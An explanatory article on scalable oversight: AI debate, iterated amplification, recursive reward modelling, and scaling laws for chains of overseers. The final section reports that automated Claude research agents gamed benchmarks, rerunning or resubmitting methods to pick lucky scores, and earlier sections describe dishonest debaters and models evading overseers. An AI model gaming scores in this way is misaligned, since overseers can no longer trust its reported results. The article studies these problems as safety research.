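Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them, to study which questions a judge could settle with the help of debate. They modeled the human judge as an algorithm that can do only a modest amount of work. Alone, it can answer only easy questions. If one model supplies answers, it can also settle questions whose answers are easy to check, as with a sudoku puzzle. If two models debate perfectly, it can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes.

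Counting prime numbers shows how debate works. Suppose Alice claims that there are 170 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. She must also say how many lie below 500 and how many above. The true figures are 95 and 73, so at least one of hers is wrong. Bob points to a half she got wrong, Alice splits it again, and after about ten rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests. If the range ran up to a 100-digit number, the debate would take about 330 rounds, although nobody could test every number in the range.

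Alice and Bob would have to know the exact count for every half, which no real model could. Irving and colleagues assumed debaters with unlimited computing power and offered the result only as an analogy. The analogy suggests that the debaters' ability, rather than the judge's, might limit which questions debate can answer.

### Debating a handwritten digit

Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate, so the researchers used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained a network to recognise a digit from four or six randomly chosen non-black pixels and used it as the judge. Two debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing one pixel at a time to the judge.

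| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest debater's win rate, liar free to change digit | Honest debater's win rate, liar committed to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

In the last column, the liar tried all nine wrong digits on each image and won if any of them succeeded. Making the liar commit in advance still helped the honest debater greatly, because a liar who can switch digits can choose one that fits the pixels revealed so far.

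The debaters chose pixels by Monte Carlo tree search, using AlphaGo Zero's exploration formula and 10,000 simulations per move. No network guided the search and the debaters learned nothing, so the experiment shows that honesty tends to win under strong play, but not that training would produce such play. The debaters couldn't lie about a pixel and could mislead only by choosing which ones to show. Even so, a dishonest debater could easily persuade the judge that a 5 was an 8. Irving and colleagues suspected this happened because an honest debater could not reveal a black pixel where an 8 would have a stroke.

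### A person in place of the rules

The rules of Go determine the winner regardless of what anyone believes about the position, whereas people tend to judge an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion. If one debater opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, the other has only a few short statements in which to correct it. Irving and colleagues suggested using several judges, training them, or finding out which people judge well, but left open whether people are good enough judges for debate to work.

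Some questions also don't reduce to one disputed point. The transit question, for example, requires weighing costs, risks and passenger numbers together. One debater could summarise all the evidence and let the other attack any part of the summary. This works when the parts can simply be added together, but Irving and colleagues weren't sure it works in general.

A debater who is losing may take risks, such as making a misleading claim. Similarly, a Go player who is behind often starts a large fight, because it might turn the game around and losing by more is no worse than losing by a little. Irving and colleagues suggested replacing the simple win or loss with a graded score, so that debaters would be penalized for gambles that make their expected result worse.

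Irving and colleagues were also unsure whether self-play would be stable. Two debaters might learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again. The first AlphaGo guarded against such cycles by training against a pool of its earlier versions. AlphaGo Zero improved smoothly without such a pool, but they knew of no theory explaining why self-play should settle on the best strategy.

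*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) later supplied part of the missing theory. For problems that fit its rules, the debater arguing for the right answer can always expect the higher payoff, even with limited computing time. Training can therefore reward the honest strategy, but it isn't guaranteed to find it.

### Feedback for each step or each game

In debate, the judge gives one verdict on the whole exchange, whereas in amplification the model gets a target for every question, including the small ones. A person who can recognise the winner of a debate may be unable to give feedback on each step. Irving and colleagues used the example of Go, where an amateur can see who won but has trouble identifying the bad moves.

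AlphaGo Zero learns from both its search and the results of its games. Imitating an amplified system is like learning from the search, and debate is like learning from the game result, although a human judge's verdict is much less reliable than a Go score.

Despite this difference, Irving and colleagues considered the two proposals nearly equivalent. Amplification needs something to answer questions, something to ask subquestions and something to combine the replies. A questioner trained to expose inconsistencies in the answers would behave like an opposing debater. Debate can be shorter than amplification. To choose the best of 1,000 holiday destinations, two debaters each name one and the judge compares the pair, while amplification by pairwise comparison needs about ten levels of questions. Christiano later said that probably either both methods would work or neither would.

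### Rewarding the outcome with an assisted judge

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) proposed helping the person who evaluates the result. They began with move 37, which AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. No human would have recommended the move, and it turned the game in AlphaGo's favour. They wanted to allow such moves while ruling out tricks such as exploiting a software bug. In Go, the rules and the score are enough to separate the two. For other tasks, they proposed training a second network, the reward model, to predict a user's feedback, and using its predictions to reward the agent.

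In recursive reward modelling, an agent trained in this way helps the user evaluate the next agent, which helps evaluate a more capable one. If the task is to write a fantasy novel, assistants could summarise the plot, check the grammar and track how the characters develop. Leike and colleagues assumed that judging a result is usually easier than producing it. They warned that the user must evaluate every important aspect, because the new agent may handle any aspect the user ignores in an arbitrary way. They also left open whether one agent's mistakes would cause larger mistakes in the next.

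In recursive reward modelling, the user judges outcomes, and the agent has to work out which of its actions led to those outcomes, as a Go program must when it learns only from wins and losses. Leike and colleagues still classed the method as a form of iterated amplification, with reward modelling in place of imitation.

Christiano agreed, and described iterated amplification as a general framework covering any way of amplifying an agent and any way of distilling the result. He didn't think a human was essential, and he expected developers to arrive at such methods whether or not they read his work, as the near-simultaneous publication of AlphaGo Zero and expert iteration suggested. Debate did not obviously fit the framework. One of the DeepMind researchers also counted AlphaGo as an instance and found it hard to say what wouldn't count. Christiano thought the framework was useful because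 it split the alignment problem into two parts, although he expected one of them to contain almost all of the difficulty.

In 2020 Hubinger gave separate names to versions that this broad definition groups together. Imitative amplification copies the amplified system's answers, while approval-based amplification seeks its approval. Recursive reward modelling can also reward a long series of actions.

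| Method | What the model learns from | What each piece of feedback covers |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Search probabilities and game results | One move or one game |
| Imitative amplification | The amplified system's answers | One question |
| Approval-based amplification | The amplified system's ratings | One answer |
| Recursive reward modelling | A model of an assisted person's feedback | The outcome of a task |
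| Debate | The judge's verdict | One debate |

Hubinger thought that rewarding longer tasks could teach useful long-term strategies, but might also lead the models inside the system to compete for control of its final answer. Debate looked efficient because self-play had done well in Go. But AlphaGo Zero trained on millions of games, and no human could judge that many debates, so debaters would have far less training data. Developers could train a model to predict the judge's verdicts, though debaters might then learn to exploit that model's errors.

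### Arguments too tangled to refute

The prime-counting debate works because Bob knows which half of Alice's answer is wrong. A dishonest debater can remove that advantage by splitting an easy question into parts so hard that the opponent can't find the false one, even when both know there is a flaw. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose without prompting in experiments reported in 2020. The 2023 protocol avoids it by requiring debaters to write out a complete argument that a person could check, but this loses the brevity that made debate attractive.

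*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the debaters' roles. Alice splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob only estimates the probability that each is true. Alice must then pick a subclaim and say whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If she has hidden a flaw so well that she can't find it herself, she can't show that any of Bob's estimates is wrong. Bob can then win with about as much computation as Alice uses.

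As a result, some true arguments lose. Suppose a conclusion depends on 100 independent steps all being correct. If each step is 99.9% likely, the conclusion is 90% likely, but if Bob puts each at 99%, the conclusion's probability falls to 37%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues guarantee a win for an honest Alice only if small changes in the estimates can't overturn her conclusion. They defend this restriction by saying that people should distrust arguments that depend on very precise estimates. An early version of their main theorem defined this condition incorrectly, and they have since corrected it.

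*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) raises the separate problem that an honest debater may still use the debate to disclose information it shouldn't.

Experiments with language models have given debate limited support. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports the improvement described in its title. According to a review of earlier studies in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), debate helps when the debaters have information the judge lacks, but otherwise it helps little and extra rounds add nothing. The MNIST experiment also gave the debaters extra information, as a stand-in for greater intelligence. A Go novice already sees the whole board and needs help with reasoning, the kind of help these studies support least. *Human-AI Complementarity* lists iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling among the methods that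 nobody had yet evaluated on realistic tasks.

### Chains of overseers

All these proposals rest on the hope that each generation of models can help supervise the next. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how often such a chain of supervision would succeed. At each step, a trusted overseer competes against a somewhat stronger model that tries to evade it. If the overseer wins, the stronger model becomes the next overseer. The chain succeeds only if the overseer wins at every step.

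Their formula shows why adding links helps only up to a point. Suppose the overseer has a 400-point Elo advantage when both sides are equally capable, skill in both overseeing and evading rises one point for each point of general ability, and the model to be supervised is 800 points above the first overseer.

| Links | Gap in general ability at each link | Chance that each link holds | Chance that the chain holds |
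|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 | 85% | 27% |

Engels and colleagues measured the real advantages by having language models play four games. For a model 400 points above the first overseer, they estimated that the best chain would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in the social deduction game Mafia, 10.0% in finding deliberately hidden flaws in code, and 9.4% in a war game about an AI trying to escape. A judge who guessed would be right half the time in debate, so that figure is close to chance. More hopefully, stronger models were better judges in the main debate test but no better at persuading judges.

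These estimates are rough. The researchers told the models to deceive rather than training them to, and estimated the models' general ability from public chatbot ratings. They also tested only single links, so they could not see whether errors carry over from one link to the next.

Google DeepMind's safety team continued to favour debate. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the team was more hopeful about improving supervision through debate, because of its theoretical properties, than about relying on strong models to generalise well from weak supervision. It still regarded tests on tasks where AI might surpass people as a crucial next step. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, team members Shah and Farquhar still recommended the 2025 document as the best account of the team's vision, but said the team now focused more on "landing things in production".

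### A method for gaining capability

By 2025 other writers were using the name iterated distillation and amplification for a way to make models more capable. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, using it in early 2027 to build a superhuman programmer. OpenBrain amplifies a model by letting it think longer, use tools and consult other AIs, then uses reinforcement learning to train the model to reach the same results faster. The scenario cites AlphaGo as the precedent, although only AlphaGo Zero and its successors trained on the results of their own search.

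In the scenario, early versions work mainly on mathematics and coding because amplification often needs a ground truth signal. OpenBrain moves beyond these fields once its models can judge less clear-cut work. That is a large assumption, since models have collapsed when trained for long periods on their own judgements. No human overseer combines the answers, and OpenBrain's safety team tries to align the new model only afterwards, whereas in Christiano's scheme amplification itself was supposed to preserve alignment.

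Deep Cogito uses the name "iterated distillation and amplification" for the method it trains its models with. *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) calls the method an "alignment strategy for general superintelligence" and says that it produced the company's open models. The announcement leads with standard benchmark scores, which mostly measure ability. *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) describes models that internalise their reasoning through repeated policy improvement instead of searching for longer. According to VentureBeat, company representative Arora compared the method to AlphaGo's self-play.

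### Automated researchers with a score to beat

Debate is meant to supply a verdict where no score exists, while Anthropic's automated alignment researchers work on problems that already have a score. In the first study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude agents the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. They chose this problem partly because they could grade the results against hidden correct labels. A score of 0 meant no improvement over the weak model, and 1 meant matching a strong model trained on correct labels.

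Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in another five days, which Anthropic says cost about $18,000. When the researchers tried one of the agents' best methods on a production model, the gain was within the margin of error. The agents also cheated, for example by rerunning a method with different random settings and picking the best score. On a set of mathematics problems they found that the most common answer was often correct, which let them bypass the weak supervisor.

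*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) extended the approach to ten problems, including deception, flattery and compliance with harmful requests. Five agents worked on each problem at once. Each agent proposed a training method, trained a small model with it for about 30 minutes, and received its scores on several benchmarks before trying again. Like tree search, this concentrates effort on methods that score well. But nobody retrained the agents on what they found, so the loop had no distillation step.

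Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score and also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen. They outperformed proposals by 28 experienced researchers, although those researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. In another test, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not received most of its usual alignment training. Within 60 hours it had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model.

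Chen and colleagues considered this work comparatively safe to automate because "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". Benchmarks, however, are easier to game than the rules of Go. A monitor found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, and the researchers excluded those runs. Some agents had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score from random variation. Anthropic also notes that some failures may be too rare or too recent to have a benchmark. Chen and colleagues count scalable oversight, the field that includes debate and iterated amplification, among the problems that are still hard to supervise, where flawed human judgement could let an automated researcher's errors go unnoticed.
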